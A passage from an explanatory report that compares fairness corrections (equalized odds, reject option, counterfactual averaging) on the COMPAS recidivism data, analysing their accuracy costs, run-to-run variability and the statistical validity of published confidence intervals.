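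*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method much closer to the original definition. It also averages two predictions of a trained model, but for the second it changes both race and the other inputs, which are set to what the causal model implies. Suppose a model predicts 0.56 for this defendant as he is, 0.52 as a white man with four priors and 0.38 as a white man with two. Arévalo and Oliva's method averages the first two predictions to get 0.54, a high-risk label. Zhou and colleagues' method averages the first and third, weighted by group share. With weights of 60% and 40%, the result is about 0.49, a low-risk label. If race affected none of the other inputs, the two methods would differ only in their weights.

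Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the model's predictions are the best possible and the causal model is correct, no other counterfactually fair predictor does better than the averaged one on the standard training losses. The proof also assumes that a person's hidden background factors are independent of race and can be determined exactly from race and the inputs. The unavoidable increase in loss depends on how much race helps predict the outcome once those background factors are known. If race doesn't help, perfect counterfactual fairness doesn't increase the loss.

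Zhou and colleagues also show that if the predictor is smooth, errors in the causal model cause only limited unfairness. When the estimated inputs are off by at most some distance, the remaining unfairness is at most that distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the score changes. But nobody knows the distance for a defendant's record, because ProPublica's data contain no information about how many times a Black defendant would have been arrested if he had been white. Zhou and colleagues' experiments used synthetic and semi-synthetic data, where the researcher decides how group membership affects everything else.

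Grabowicz and colleagues suggest an intermediate method that needs less causal knowledge. If race has unfairly influenced one input, the user first models that input and averages race out of it. The user then puts the corrected value into the main model and averages over race again. For the COMPAS data, that would mean predicting each defendant's number of prior arrests from race and other facts, then removing the part due to race. The county would still have to decide how much of the racial difference in arrests is unfair.

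## The measured costs side by side

Arévalo and Oliva tested the three corrections on the COMPAS data with the same three models: logistic regression; a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data; and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The results are means over repeated runs.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Accuracy cost | AOD | DPD |
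|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 66.6% | | −0.203 | −0.236 |
| | Equalized odds | 62.0% | 4.6 | −0.002 | −0.033 |
| | Reject option | 65.4% | 1.2 | +0.012 | −0.022 |
| | Averaging | 66.5% | 0.1 | −0.131 | −0.163 |
| Random forest | None | 66.2% | | −0.149 | −0.183 |
| | Equalized odds | 62.3% | 3.9 | +0.005 | −0.027 |
| | Reject option | 65.0% | 1.1 | +0.017 | −0.017 |
| | Averaging | 65.5% | 0.6 | −0.101 | −0.134 |
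| XGBoost | None | 66.2% | | −0.150 | −0.182 |
| | Equalized odds | 62.4% | 3.8 | −0.004 | −0.035 |
| | Reject option | 65.3% | 0.9 | +0.016 | −0.018 |
| | Averaging | 65.6% | 0.6 | −0.110 | −0.141 |

(The costs come from unrounded figures.)

In ProPublica's published records, always guessing "no re-arrest" is right for about 53% of Black and white defendants combined. The uncorrected models are roughly 13 percentage points more accurate than that. Equalized odds removes about a third of this gain, the reject option less than a tenth, and counterfactual averaging at most a twentieth.

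Arévalo and Oliva conclude that counterfactual averaging is the most effective of the three corrections. The accuracy column supports this conclusion, but the corrections remove very different amounts of the gap between the groups.

### Averaging is cheap partly because it does less

Equalized odds and the reject option each removed at least 80% of the AOD and the DPD. Counterfactual averaging removed 27% to 36% of the AOD and 22% to 31% of the DPD. After averaging with logistic regression, Black defendants were still about 13 percentage points less likely to get a low-risk label than white defendants with the same outcome.

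Dividing each accuracy cost by the amount of DPD removed makes the corrections easier to compare.

| Accuracy points lost per 10 points of DPD removed | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Reject option | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Averaging | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Averaging clearly lost the least accuracy with logistic regression. With the two tree-based models, it lost two to three times as much as the reject option for the same reduction in the gap. The true difference is probably larger, because the reject option loses more accuracy per label as its region widens. A region just wide enough to match averaging's reduction should therefore lose less accuracy per point than the wide one in the table. An agency that wants a partial correction for a tree-based model should also try a narrow reject option, if it may use a defendant's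 race when making the decision.

With logistic regression, averaging lowered accuracy by 0.09 points and moved the DPD by 7.25, close to what a uniform race effect of 6 points would produce. The tree-based models lost about seven times as much accuracy while closing less of the gap, which a small, uniform race effect cannot explain. The trees may use race irregularly, raising the scores of some Black defendants and lowering those of others. Averaging would then change labels in both directions, and those changes would cancel in the DPD but still reduce accuracy. Counting the changed labels in each direction would test this.

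The abstract puts the loss from averaging within 0.5 percentage points, but the random forest and XGBoost each lost slightly more than 0.6 points on COMPAS. The abstract also understates the paper's best fairness results. It reports maximum reductions of 38% in DPD and 45% in AOD, but the largest reductions in the tables are 53% in DPD, for logistic regression on the German credit data, and 92% in AOD, for the logistic regression on the Adult data whose results looked impossible. Neither of the abstract's maximums describes what averaging achieved on COMPAS.

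### What an AOD near zero establishes

Equalized odds and the reject option both bring the AOD close to zero, but only equalized odds is designed to match both error rates. The AOD averages signed gaps, so gaps of opposite sign can cancel. The reject option's AOD of +0.012 with logistic regression could come from two gaps of about one percentage point, or from one gap of +0.060 and another of −0.036. Gaps of opposite sign in different runs can also cancel in the mean across runs.

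Arévalo and Oliva define a measure that would distinguish these cases, the larger of the two absolute gaps, but leave it out of their results tables. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the FPR and TPR gaps separately.

The DPD adds little evidence beyond the AOD. It is 3.1 to 3.4 points below the AOD in all twelve rows of the COMPAS table, because it is a weighted average of the same two gaps that the AOD averages, shifted by the difference in base rates. The weights are nearly equal because almost half of the defendants have a new arrest.

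Equalized odds brings the AOD near zero and leaves a DPD of about −0.03, which follows from the difference in base rates. The reject option falls roughly halfway between zero AOD and zero DPD, with a slightly positive AOD and a slightly negative DPD. The table lists these two small values separately, but they reflect the same success.

### Why the reject option costs about a quarter as much

The reject option limits the loss of accuracy by changing the model's least confident labels. *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) extends this reasoning to any correction. For a model that predicts each person's true probability of re-arrest and uses a threshold of 0.5, each person's contribution to the accuracy cost is the model's confidence in their label (0 for a toss-up, 1 for a certainty) multiplied by the chance that the correction changes that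 label. The correction's accuracy cost is the average of these contributions.

For each person, Chen and colleagues calculate how much changing the label would affect the gap, then divide that by the model's confidence in the label. They call the result a *bias score* and prove that the most accurate way to meet a given limit on the DPD is to change the labels with the highest bias scores.

The reject option mostly changes the labels the model is least confident about, while a lottery on labels ignores confidence. If a correction changes the same share of labels in each group, moving the DPD by about 20 points requires changing the labels of about 10% of people. On that estimate, the reject option with logistic regression lost about 12 correct labels for every 100 it changed, and equalized odds lost about four times as many.

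This explanation assumes that Arévalo and Oliva used the label version of equalized odds, but they describe the correction as changing thresholds and do not name the software. The assumption is still reasonable because the accuracy loss of 3.8 to 4.6 points is close to the 3.5 points that a label lottery loses on COMPAS's own labels.

The reject option also loses less accuracy partly because its goal is less demanding. In the online tutorial that applied Fairlearn to the COMPAS data, thresholds on scores had to match both error rates, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points on the training data, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 points for the reject option. A county that needs full equalized odds should not expect a loss as small as the reject option's.

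Chen and colleagues found a similar difference on a much larger dataset of about 200,000 face photographs. They predicted labels such as "attractive" or "big nose" and tried to equalize error rates by sex or age, testing six combinations of label and group. The equalized odds correction of Hardt and colleagues lost between 3.9 and 10.6 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues' own rule, at its strictest setting, lost between 0.9 and 5.1 points. Both methods left gaps of at most 4 points. Chen and colleagues also describe the Hardt correction as setting a threshold for each group, but losses that large suggest that they applied it to predicted labels.

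### Other experiments on the COMPAS data

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) independently estimated how much score-based corrections reduce accuracy. They trained a small neural network, with race among its inputs, on 30% of the 5,278 Black and white defendants. They fitted the corrections on another 35%, tested them on the rest, and repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds. With each correction, they aimed to keep the gaps it targeted within 5 points. The gaps below are absolute values.

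| Correction | Accuracy | DPD | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Group thresholds for demographic parity | 67% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Group thresholds for equalized odds | 67% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Jiang and Dobriban's method, for parity, equalized odds and equal PPV together | 61% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
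| An older label-flipping method with the same three aims | 63% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Group thresholds lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, similar to the reject option in Arévalo and Oliva's experiment. Because accuracy was rounded to whole percentages, the true drop could be anywhere from just above zero to just under two points. The agreement is reassuring because the two experiments used different models. They may also have used different outcomes, since Jiang and Dobriban used `is_recid`, which includes some arrests after the two-year mark.

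Oddly, the thresholds for demographic parity narrowed the error-rate gaps more than the thresholds for equalized odds did. This is because, on these data, a DPD of −0.05 corresponds to an average error-rate gap (AOD) of only about −0.02, while the equalized odds thresholds only had to bring both error-rate gaps within 5 points on the fitting data. The TPR gap then grew to 9 points on new people.

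Both sets of thresholds doubled the PPV gap, so the meaning of a high-risk label differed more between Black and white defendants. Keeping that gap small as well brought the total loss of accuracy to about 7 points. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best rates that any correction of this model could reach if it were fitted on the test outcomes themselves, and these gave an accuracy of only 62%. Most of the loss therefore comes from satisfying ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria at once, and a better algorithm could not have avoided it. Even then, the difference between the groups in how often a low-risk label was wrong rose from 3 points to 15.

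The label-flipping method lost 5 points of accuracy and barely changed the DPD. Jiang and Dobriban had to repair some of the output from the method's published code, which may have harmed its results. The case still shows that a loss of accuracy is not evidence that a correction worked.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tests AIF360's versions of equalized odds and the reject option on 5,050 defendants, with 20 random seeds and the same three kinds of model as Arévalo and Oliva. Its main question is whether fairness corrections still work on models trained on private synthetic data. Such data are artificial records that software generates from real ones, with enough added noise to limit what anyone could learn about a particular person. The paper also tests each correction on the real records.

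Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried eight corrections across four datasets, and equalized odds and the reject option gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. They present their COMPAS results as charts, which do not allow an exact comparison of the accuracy lost. Their models also take COMPAS's own low, medium or high rating as an input, so they partly learn to revise the commercial score.

Their formula for ranking corrections is easy to apply to other results. It measures the distance from an ideal of perfect accuracy and no gap, giving equal weight to the squares of the two shortfalls. On Arévalo and Oliva's COMPAS figures for accuracy and DPD, it ranks the reject option first for every model, followed by averaging, equalized odds and no correction. The equal weights are arbitrary, and a county might well prefer others, but averaging would rank first only if accuracy counted for much more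 than the gap.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also tested calibrated equalized odds, which Geoff Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2017, when researchers were looking for a compromise between the two sides of the COMPAS dispute. It tries to narrow the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Its results varied more between datasets and measures than those of equalized odds or the reject option. Arévalo and Oliva also use it in a comparison across 25 thresholds, but they leave out equalized odds and the reject option. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether averaging would remain more accurate than those two corrections at a different threshold.

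Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to counties that may not use race when making a decision. Their rule estimates from the other inputs how likely a defendant is to be Black or white. On the COMPAS data, averaged over three runs, it gave a worse balance of accuracy and demographic parity than a method that used the recorded race. They attribute this to the small dataset, which makes the estimates of both race and re-arrest unreliable.

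### Income and credit data change the order

Arévalo and Oliva ran the same comparison on the Adult data, where the models predict whether a person has a high income and the groups are men and women. They also ran it on German credit records, where the models predict whether an applicant is a good risk and the groups are divided at age 25. The costs below cover all three models, and a negative cost means accuracy rose.

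| Data | Share of people with the rarer outcome | Equalized odds | Reject option | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | About 47% | 3.8 to 4.6 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| German credit | 30% | 1.6 to 2.3 | 5.0 to 5.7 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Adult | About 24% | 2.5 to 2.8 | 6.3 to 6.7 | −0.4 to 0.3 |

On COMPAS, the reject option lowers accuracy much less than equalized odds does, but on the other two datasets it lowers accuracy more than twice as much. Equalized odds lowers accuracy less on those two datasets than on COMPAS, partly because the uncorrected AOD is closer to zero, at −0.04 to −0.10 compared with −0.15 to −0.20 on COMPAS.

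The reject option loses more accuracy as the two outcomes become less balanced, probably because AIF360 searches for the setting that maximises balanced accuracy. This puts the best threshold at the share of people with a high income, about 0.24 on the Adult data. A person with a 35% chance of a high income then gets the high-income label, which is wrong 65% of the time.

On the Adult data, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.24 would reduce plain accuracy even without a fairness requirement, so much of the 6-point loss there is probably due to the threshold change rather than to fairness. On COMPAS, the threshold hardly moves, because the best one for balanced accuracy is about 0.47. AIF360's equalized odds correction avoids this extra loss because it works on predicted labels and cannot move the threshold.

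This explanation is an inference, because Arévalo and Oliva don't say which implementation of the reject option they used, but their fairness results support it. AIF360 searches by default for a DPD between −0.05 and 0.05, and the reject option's DPD on the Adult data is just inside that range for all three models, at −0.046, −0.047 and −0.049. Angelozzi and Arcolezi, who used AIF360, saw a related effect with logistic regression on the Adult data. Several corrections appeared to reduce accuracy, but most of the loss disappeared when they used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Their uncorrected model had missed many high earners, and the corrected models identified more of them.

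A poor choice of objective can still do real harm if the labels matter. On the German credit data, the reject option left logistic regression at 68.4% accuracy and XGBoost at 69.3%, both below the 70% achieved by calling every applicant a good risk. On the Adult data, the reject option moved the AOD from between −0.07 and −0.10 to about +0.10, so the gap in errors grew and favoured the other group. High incomes are much less common among women than among men in these data, so giving both groups nearly equal shares of high-income labels requires quite unequal error rates.

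The Adult results also appear to contain a copying mistake. For the random forest, the DPD after equalized odds is identical to the uncorrected one, −0.1928, and so are its interval and standard deviation. But accuracy fell by 2.7 points and the AOD shrank from −0.085 to −0.003, so the correction must have changed many labels, and it is very unlikely to have left all three DPD figures exactly the same.

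### Costs near zero in other public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that making models fairer barely reduced their accuracy in four settings, including one with jail records. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail, and could reach 500 of them in four months. The models ranked residents who had a history of mental health needs and had left jail within the past three years. About 12% of these residents were booked into jail again within a year.

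Without a correction, the true positive rate, meaning the share of people who would return to jail that the chosen models found, was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates matched and the list still had 500 names. In their first test, which compared white and non-white residents, the share of listed people who returned to jail fell by an average of only 0.06 percentage points across all the models.

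The other settings were housing inspections in San José, school dropout in El Salvador and a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies. The correction changed the share of correct choices on the list by no more than one point in any of the four settings. Rodolfa and colleagues also mention an earlier project in Los Angeles, which used predictions to offer social services as an alternative to jail. Group thresholds caused a very modest loss there.

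These results do not contradict the COMPAS figures, because the programmes used a less demanding correction. They equalized only one error rate and always used scores. They measured success by the share of correct choices on a short list. One fewer correct choice out of 500 lowers that share by 0.2 points but would barely change an accuracy figure for the whole population. The Johnson County models also had more accuracy to lose. Their lists were more than four times as accurate as random selection, a margin of at least 36 points, compared with about 13 for the COMPAS models.

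Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the loss of accuracy might be larger elsewhere. First, the list may be longer. Near the cutoff of a short list, people who will have the outcome are common in every group, so replacing a person from one group with a person from another usually swaps one correct choice for another. A longer list includes people with lower scores, where closing the same gap takes more changes. COMPAS labels 46% of defendants as medium or high risk, which makes it an extreme case of a long list. Second, the inputs may predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

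Their own data give little support to the first reason. When they varied the length of the Johnson County list, the corrected and uncorrected models made essentially the same share of correct choices at every length tested. Length might still matter for lists that include nearly half the population, but that is a guess.

The number of error rates that must match may matter more. In another COMPAS test, Jiang and Dobriban used group thresholds that targeted only the TPR and allowed a gap of up to 10 points. The TPR gap fell from 0.27 to 0.14 and the FPR gap from 0.19 to 0.08, while accuracy stayed at 68%. A county that would accept half of the original gap might therefore lose almost no accuracy, even on the COMPAS data.

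## Why results differ from run to run

The accuracy costs in the previous section are means, and individual runs vary widely around them. Arévalo and Oliva report the standard deviation (SD) of each result, which is roughly how far a typical run is from the mean. The table shows the range of SDs across their three models on the COMPAS data, in percentage points (an AOD or DPD of 0.01 is one point).

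| Correction | SD of accuracy | SD of AOD | SD of DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 1.4 | 4.3 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Equalized odds | 1.7 to 2.5 | 4.1 to 5.0 | 4.0 to 4.8 |
| Reject option | 1.4 to 1.7 | 4.7 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 6.9 |
| Averaging | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 3.1 to 3.5 |

### What changes, and how to isolate it

A new random split changes who is in the training, fitting and test parts at once. Many scripts also change the training seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. To measure one source of variation, a team has to vary it and hold the others fixed.

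| Source | Which methods it affects | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test part | All | Keep one trained and corrected model, and redraw the test people |
| People in the training part | All | Keep the seed and the other two parts, redraw the training people, then retrain and refit |
| Training seed | Random forests, and XGBoost if it samples rows or columns | Keep all three parts, and retrain with a new seed |
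| People in the fitting part | Equalized odds and the reject option | Keep the model and the test part, and refit the correction on new people |
| The lottery | Equalized odds on labels | Keep everything, including the fitted probabilities, and draw again |

When sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.5 points combine to 1.3 points, not 1.7. A small source therefore adds little to the total when another is much larger.

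Published experiments often vary the sources of randomness together. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses one seed for both the model's starting values and the train–test split, so its five repeats cannot show how much each contributes to the differences in results.

Passing a seed to IBM's equalized odds code makes its random draws repeatable, but the code does this by resetting NumPy's shared random number generator. If the script then uses the same generator to split the data again, supposedly independent splits can come out alike. Giving the splits their own generator avoids this.

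### Accuracy varies mostly because of the test set

Arévalo and Oliva do not give the size of their test set. If it was 30% of the 5,278 Black and white defendants, it had about 1,580 people. The accuracy of a model that is right 66.6% of the time would then have an SD of √(0.666 × 0.334 / 1,580), or 1.2 points, purely because of who is in the test set. The reported SDs for uncorrected models are 1.2 to 1.4 points.

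The 30% assumption also fits the paper's other datasets. It implies a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the Adult data (48,842 people), where the reported values are 0.3 to 0.4, and 2.5 points on the German credit data (1,000 people), where they are 2.7 to 2.8.

The match on COMPAS looks slightly closer than it is, because the repeated test sets are drawn from the same 5,278 people and overlap. Correcting for this overlap lowers the test set's contribution to about 1.0 point, which is still at least half of the variance.

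Equalized odds raises the SD of accuracy to between 1.7 and 2.5 points, but its lottery does not explain the increase. On ProPublica's counts, redrawing the lottery for the same 1,580 people gives an SD of only 0.7 points. A fixed lottery rule that is right 61.6% of the time has an SD of 1.2 points, which already includes variation from both the draw and the choice of test people.

The increase therefore probably comes from the fitted rule changing between runs. Chance variation in the 1,055 people used for fitting seems too small to explain it, since it would move accuracy by only about 0.4 points. A few runs with very bad fits could explain the increase. If three runs in a hundred had an accuracy of 50%, the SD would rise from 1.4 to 2.5, the figure for the random forest. This is a guess, because Arévalo and Oliva do not publish results for individual runs, but it is a good reason to plot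 every run when repeating the experiment.

### Fairness gaps vary more

Fairness gaps depend on much smaller groups than the full test set. A test set of 1,580 people contains only about 380 white defendants without a new arrest and 250 with one. Even if a correction truly equalized both error rates, chance in the test set would give the FPR gap an SD of 3.4 points and the TPR gap an SD of 3.8. The AOD would have a lower SD, 2.5 points, because it averages the two gaps.

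The correction is fitted on 1,055 people, and chance errors in their data also carry over into it. This barely affects accuracy, but it adds about as much variation to the gap as the choice of test data does. Together, the two sources give the gap an SD of about 3.5 points, compared with the reported 4.1 to 5.0.

For logistic regression with equalized odds, the average odds difference (AOD) has a mean of −0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.050. Single runs therefore commonly have gaps of up to 0.10 in either direction, about half the size of the gap before correction. With the reject option, the standard deviation is 0.071, so most runs fall between −0.13 and +0.15. If Arévalo and Oliva used AIF360's search, this spread may be partly due to small changes in the fitting data, which can greatly change the thresholds the search picks.

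Counterfactual averaging makes the gap between racial groups vary less from run to run. For the random forest, it reduces the standard deviation of the average odds difference from 0.059 to 0.035. Random variation from the choice of test set should be about the same with or without averaging, so the forest's use of race probably varies a good deal between training samples, and averaging removes that variation.

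### What this means for one deployed model

An agency deploys one model with one fitted correction, so it gets the result of a single run rather than the mean of many. Chance in the test part affects only the agency's measurement of the gap, but chance in the training and fitting parts affects the deployed rule, and therefore the defendants it labels, until the agency refits it.

Removing the 2.5 points due to test-set chance from the AOD's standard deviation leaves about 4.3 points for logistic regression with equalized odds and 6.6 with the reject option. If the gaps are normally distributed, about a quarter of the rules fitted by equalized odds would have an underlying AOD of more than 0.05 in either direction, compared with nearly half for the reject option.

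The agency therefore needs to test its own rule rather than rely on a published average. A test on 1,580 defendants measures the AOD with an SD of 2.5 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 10,000 defendants. Fitting the rule on more defendants improves the rule itself. Fixing the seed only makes the result repeatable, and choosing the best-looking of twenty runs partly selects for luck in which defendants were used for testing.

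### Studies of splits and seeds

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) drew attention to this variation between runs, which they believed nobody had reported before. They ran several fairness methods on five datasets, including 6,167 people from ProPublica's file. They used the same ten random splits for every method, with two-thirds of the people for training and one-third for testing.

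Friedler and colleagues found that no method was best on every dataset, and that each method's results varied greatly from one random split of the data to another. On the Adult data, one method seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its fairness varied so much that they thought it might be a less desirable choice. They recommended reporting results over a moderate number of random splits.

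The study is good evidence that one split is not enough, but it does not measure the stability of the three corrections here, because all the methods it tested change the data or the training. An SD estimated from only ten splits can also easily be 40% too high or too low. *FairPrep* (2019) reports a failed attempt to reproduce these results directly, but its own experiments with default settings showed similar variability. It also points out that Friedler and colleagues had not tuned the ordinary models underlying some of the methods, which may account for part of the spread.

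Newer work separates the effect of the training seed from the effect of which people are sampled. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech recognition models that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, the group the models served worst, the spread across the six models was 2.7 times as wide as the interval from resampling one model's test data. Resampling alone would therefore miss most of this variation. The result matters less for the COMPAS models, because a logistic regression with a standard solver has no seed effect, and adding trees to a random forest reduces the effect.

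*Fairness Theatre* (2026) found almost no variation when it reran a correction without a lottery over 20 seeds. When the correction targeted residency, it changed 706 predictions in every run. When it targeted age, it changed 86 in 19 runs and 87 in the other. This stability is little evidence of how the correction would behave on a new sample of people. It also does not show that the correction is good, since every run left the false positive rate for the international group at 77%.

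*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues against using random test sets at all, because fairness measured on them can be wrong. It proposes choosing test people by propensity score matching, which pairs similar people from different groups. This could help explain why a gap between groups exists, but a county that wants to know its actual error rates still needs a test set that resembles the defendants it sees.

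### The same person, a different label

Accuracy can stay steady while individual predictions change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by holding out a test set and training 101 models on random resamples of the remaining data, with the same solver and settings each time. They repeated the procedure on ten train-test splits.

Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the chance that two of these models give a person the same label. If a share q of the models label the person high risk, self-consistency is about 1 − 2q(1 − q). It equals 1 when all the models give the same label and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A split of 82 to 18 gives 0.70.

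With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their labels depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on. Logistic regression was much steadier, with an average self-consistency of 0.88 over 100,100 models and almost no difference between white and non-white defendants.

Even so, two of these logistic regressions would disagree about roughly 12% of defendants. The equalized odds lottery changed about 10% of labels, using ProPublica's counts, so retraining on a new sample can change as many labels as the correction. However, the models in this study had 404 inputs and were trained on only a few thousand people. A logistic regression with six inputs should be considerably more stable.

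The random draw used to equalize odds also makes labels vary between runs. Based on ProPublica's counts, two draws with the same fitted probabilities would give different labels to about 17% of defendants. A county can limit this variation by drawing once for each case and recording the result, so that rerunning the software does not change anyone's label.

### Averaging many models does not remove the disparity

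Cooper and colleagues suggest letting the 101 models vote and making no prediction for people whose self-consistency is below 0.75. A second version first replaces each model with a vote of 51 models, which leaves fewer people without a prediction. They conclude that most fairness benchmarks, including COMPAS, are close to fair after accounting for this arbitrariness, even without a fairness correction. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they report average gaps between white and non-white defendants of 2.1 points in false positives and 2.4 in missed re-arrests.

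But the COMPAS tables must be giving false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group. For non-white defendants, the reported false positive rate of 14.7% and false negative rate of 18.3% add up to the overall error rate of 33.0%, and the same is true throughout the tables. The usual rates would not add up this way, because the false positive rate is a share of actual negatives and the false negative rate is a share of actual positives.

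The tables imply that 48.9% of non-white defendants and 38.9% of white defendants were arrested again, which is enough to calculate the proper rates. The gaps below are in percentage points. Non-white defendants have more false positives, and white defendants have more false negatives.

| Model | Method | False positive gap | Missed re-arrest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Single models, on average | 8 | 16 |
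| | Vote of 101 models | 9 | 21 |
| | Vote of 101 averaged models | 7 | 18 |
| Random forest | Single models, on average | 9 | 12 |
| | Vote of 101 models | 10 | 27 |
| | Vote of 101 averaged models | 13 | 17 |

(The votes cover only people who got a prediction.)

The disparity therefore existed before voting, which mostly widened it. The share of people labelled high risk, which needs no rescaling, shows the same pattern. With random forests, the gap in this share between white and non-white defendants rose from 13 percentage points to 24 with the first kind of vote and 19 with the second. This is probably because labels assigned partly at random cannot differ much between groups. The equalized odds lottery is designed to use this effect, whereas voting removes the randomness and so reveals the underlying difference.

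Single models varied a great deal. Among 1,010 random forests, the gap in false positive rates ranged from about zero to about 23 points after approximate rescaling. The paper presents some of these forests as unfair to white defendants, but the three with the largest reported gaps against white defendants had nearly equal false positive rates.

The finding about individual labels is unaffected, because self-consistency does not use the outcomes. Voting is still a good way to make labels steadier. About 23% of defendants fell below the 0.75 limit for self-consistency with single logistic regressions, compared with about 4% with averaged ones. For random forests, averaging reduced the share from 54% to 11%. An agency that averages its models should fit its fairness correction afterwards, because the averaged model may have a larger gap to correct.

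## What a 95% interval over repeated runs shows

Arévalo and Oliva give a 95% interval with every mean in their tables. For logistic regression with the equalized odds correction on the COMPAS data, the mean accuracy is 62.0% and the interval runs from 61.7% to 62.3%. That is very narrow, given that accuracy across single runs has an SD of 1.7 points. The width depends on the number of runs, which is limited only by computer time.

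### Working out the number of runs

The paper states neither the number of runs nor the formula for the intervals, but its tables contain enough to work out both. The ordinary 95% interval for the mean of J runs is

mean ± t × SD/√J

where t is a multiplier that depends slightly on J and equals 1.98 for 100 runs. After the equalized odds correction with logistic regression, the AOD has an SD of 0.0503 and an interval from −0.0117 to +0.0083. Half the width of that interval is 0.0100, and 1.98 × 0.0503/√100 is also 0.0100. The formula reproduces all 24 COMPAS intervals for the AOD and DPD, within rounding. Neither 99 nor 101 runs would do so, which makes it almost certain that Arévalo and Oliva made 100.

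Eleven of the twelve accuracy intervals fit as well. The exception is the uncorrected logistic regression, whose interval is ±0.33 points although its SD of 1.4 implies ±0.28. An SD of about 1.7 would fit, and the next two rows of the table both have that SD, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake. This row is the baseline for three of the accuracy costs. The calculations below use 1.4. Using 1.7 would widen the intervals for those three costs by about a tenth but wouldn't change any conclusion.

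### An average over splits of one dataset

The interval of ±0.3 points reflects only the uncertainty about where the mean accuracy would settle if Arévalo and Oliva kept splitting the same records at random. With 10,000 runs, it would shrink to ±0.03 points without any new defendants. More splits of old records give little information about how the correction would perform on defendants a county has not yet seen, which is what the county wants to know.

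The SD stays about the same however many runs a team makes, while the interval narrows with every additional run, even for a very unstable method. Arévalo and Oliva cite both the narrow intervals and the low SDs as a sign of stable performance, but only the SD measures stability.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they aren't, because they share people. If the test set is 30% of the data, which fits the paper's SDs, each defendant is in the test set in about 30 of the 100 runs. The experiment then produces about 158,000 test predictions, all for the same 5,278 people. On average, any two runs share 30% of their test people and 70% of their training people. If these records contained unusually many predictable defendants, all 100 runs would tend to overstate accuracy, and averaging them would not reveal the problem.

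### Correcting for shared people

*Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2003) gives a simple correction for correlation between runs. Suppose each run's result has variance V and any two results have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of the mean of J runs is then V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), and the V × ρ part does not shrink as J grows. The variance observed between runs is, on average, only V × (1 − ρ), because anything the runs share shifts all their results together. Multiplying the observed variance by the ratio of these two expressions, 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), therefore estimates the variance of the mean.

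Nobody knows ρ, and it is difficult to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with what they call a "naive surrogate". They assume that a model's error on a person depends on that person and on the size of the training part, but not on who is in the training part. The correlation then equals the test part's share of the data, and the standard error becomes

SE = SD × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

With 100 runs and a 70/30 split, the square root is 0.66, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary formula, so every interval becomes about 6.6 times as wide. The accuracy after equalized odds is then 62.0% ± 2.2 points.

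An accuracy cost is the difference between the mean accuracies of the corrected and uncorrected models, so its uncertainty depends on both. Under the table's assumption that the two models are independent, the SD of the difference is √(SD₁² + SD₂²). All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy cost | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Equalized odds | 4.6 | ±0.4 | ±2.9 |
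| | Reject option | 1.2 | ±0.4 | ±2.9 |
| | Averaging | 0.1 | ±0.4 | ±2.5 |
| Random forest | Equalized odds | 3.9 | ±0.6 | ±3.8 |
| | Reject option | 1.1 | ±0.4 | ±2.7 |
| | Averaging | 0.6 | ±0.4 | ±2.6 |
| XGBoost | Equalized odds | 3.8 | ±0.5 | ±3.3 |
| | Reject option | 0.9 | ±0.4 | ±2.4 |
| | Averaging | 0.6 | ±0.4 | ±2.3 |

With the ordinary intervals, eight of the nine costs appear to be real. Of the corrected intervals, only those for equalized odds exclude zero, and the one for the random forest does so narrowly. The published figures also do not establish that the reject option loses more accuracy than averaging. With logistic regression, that difference is 1.1 ± 2.8 points.

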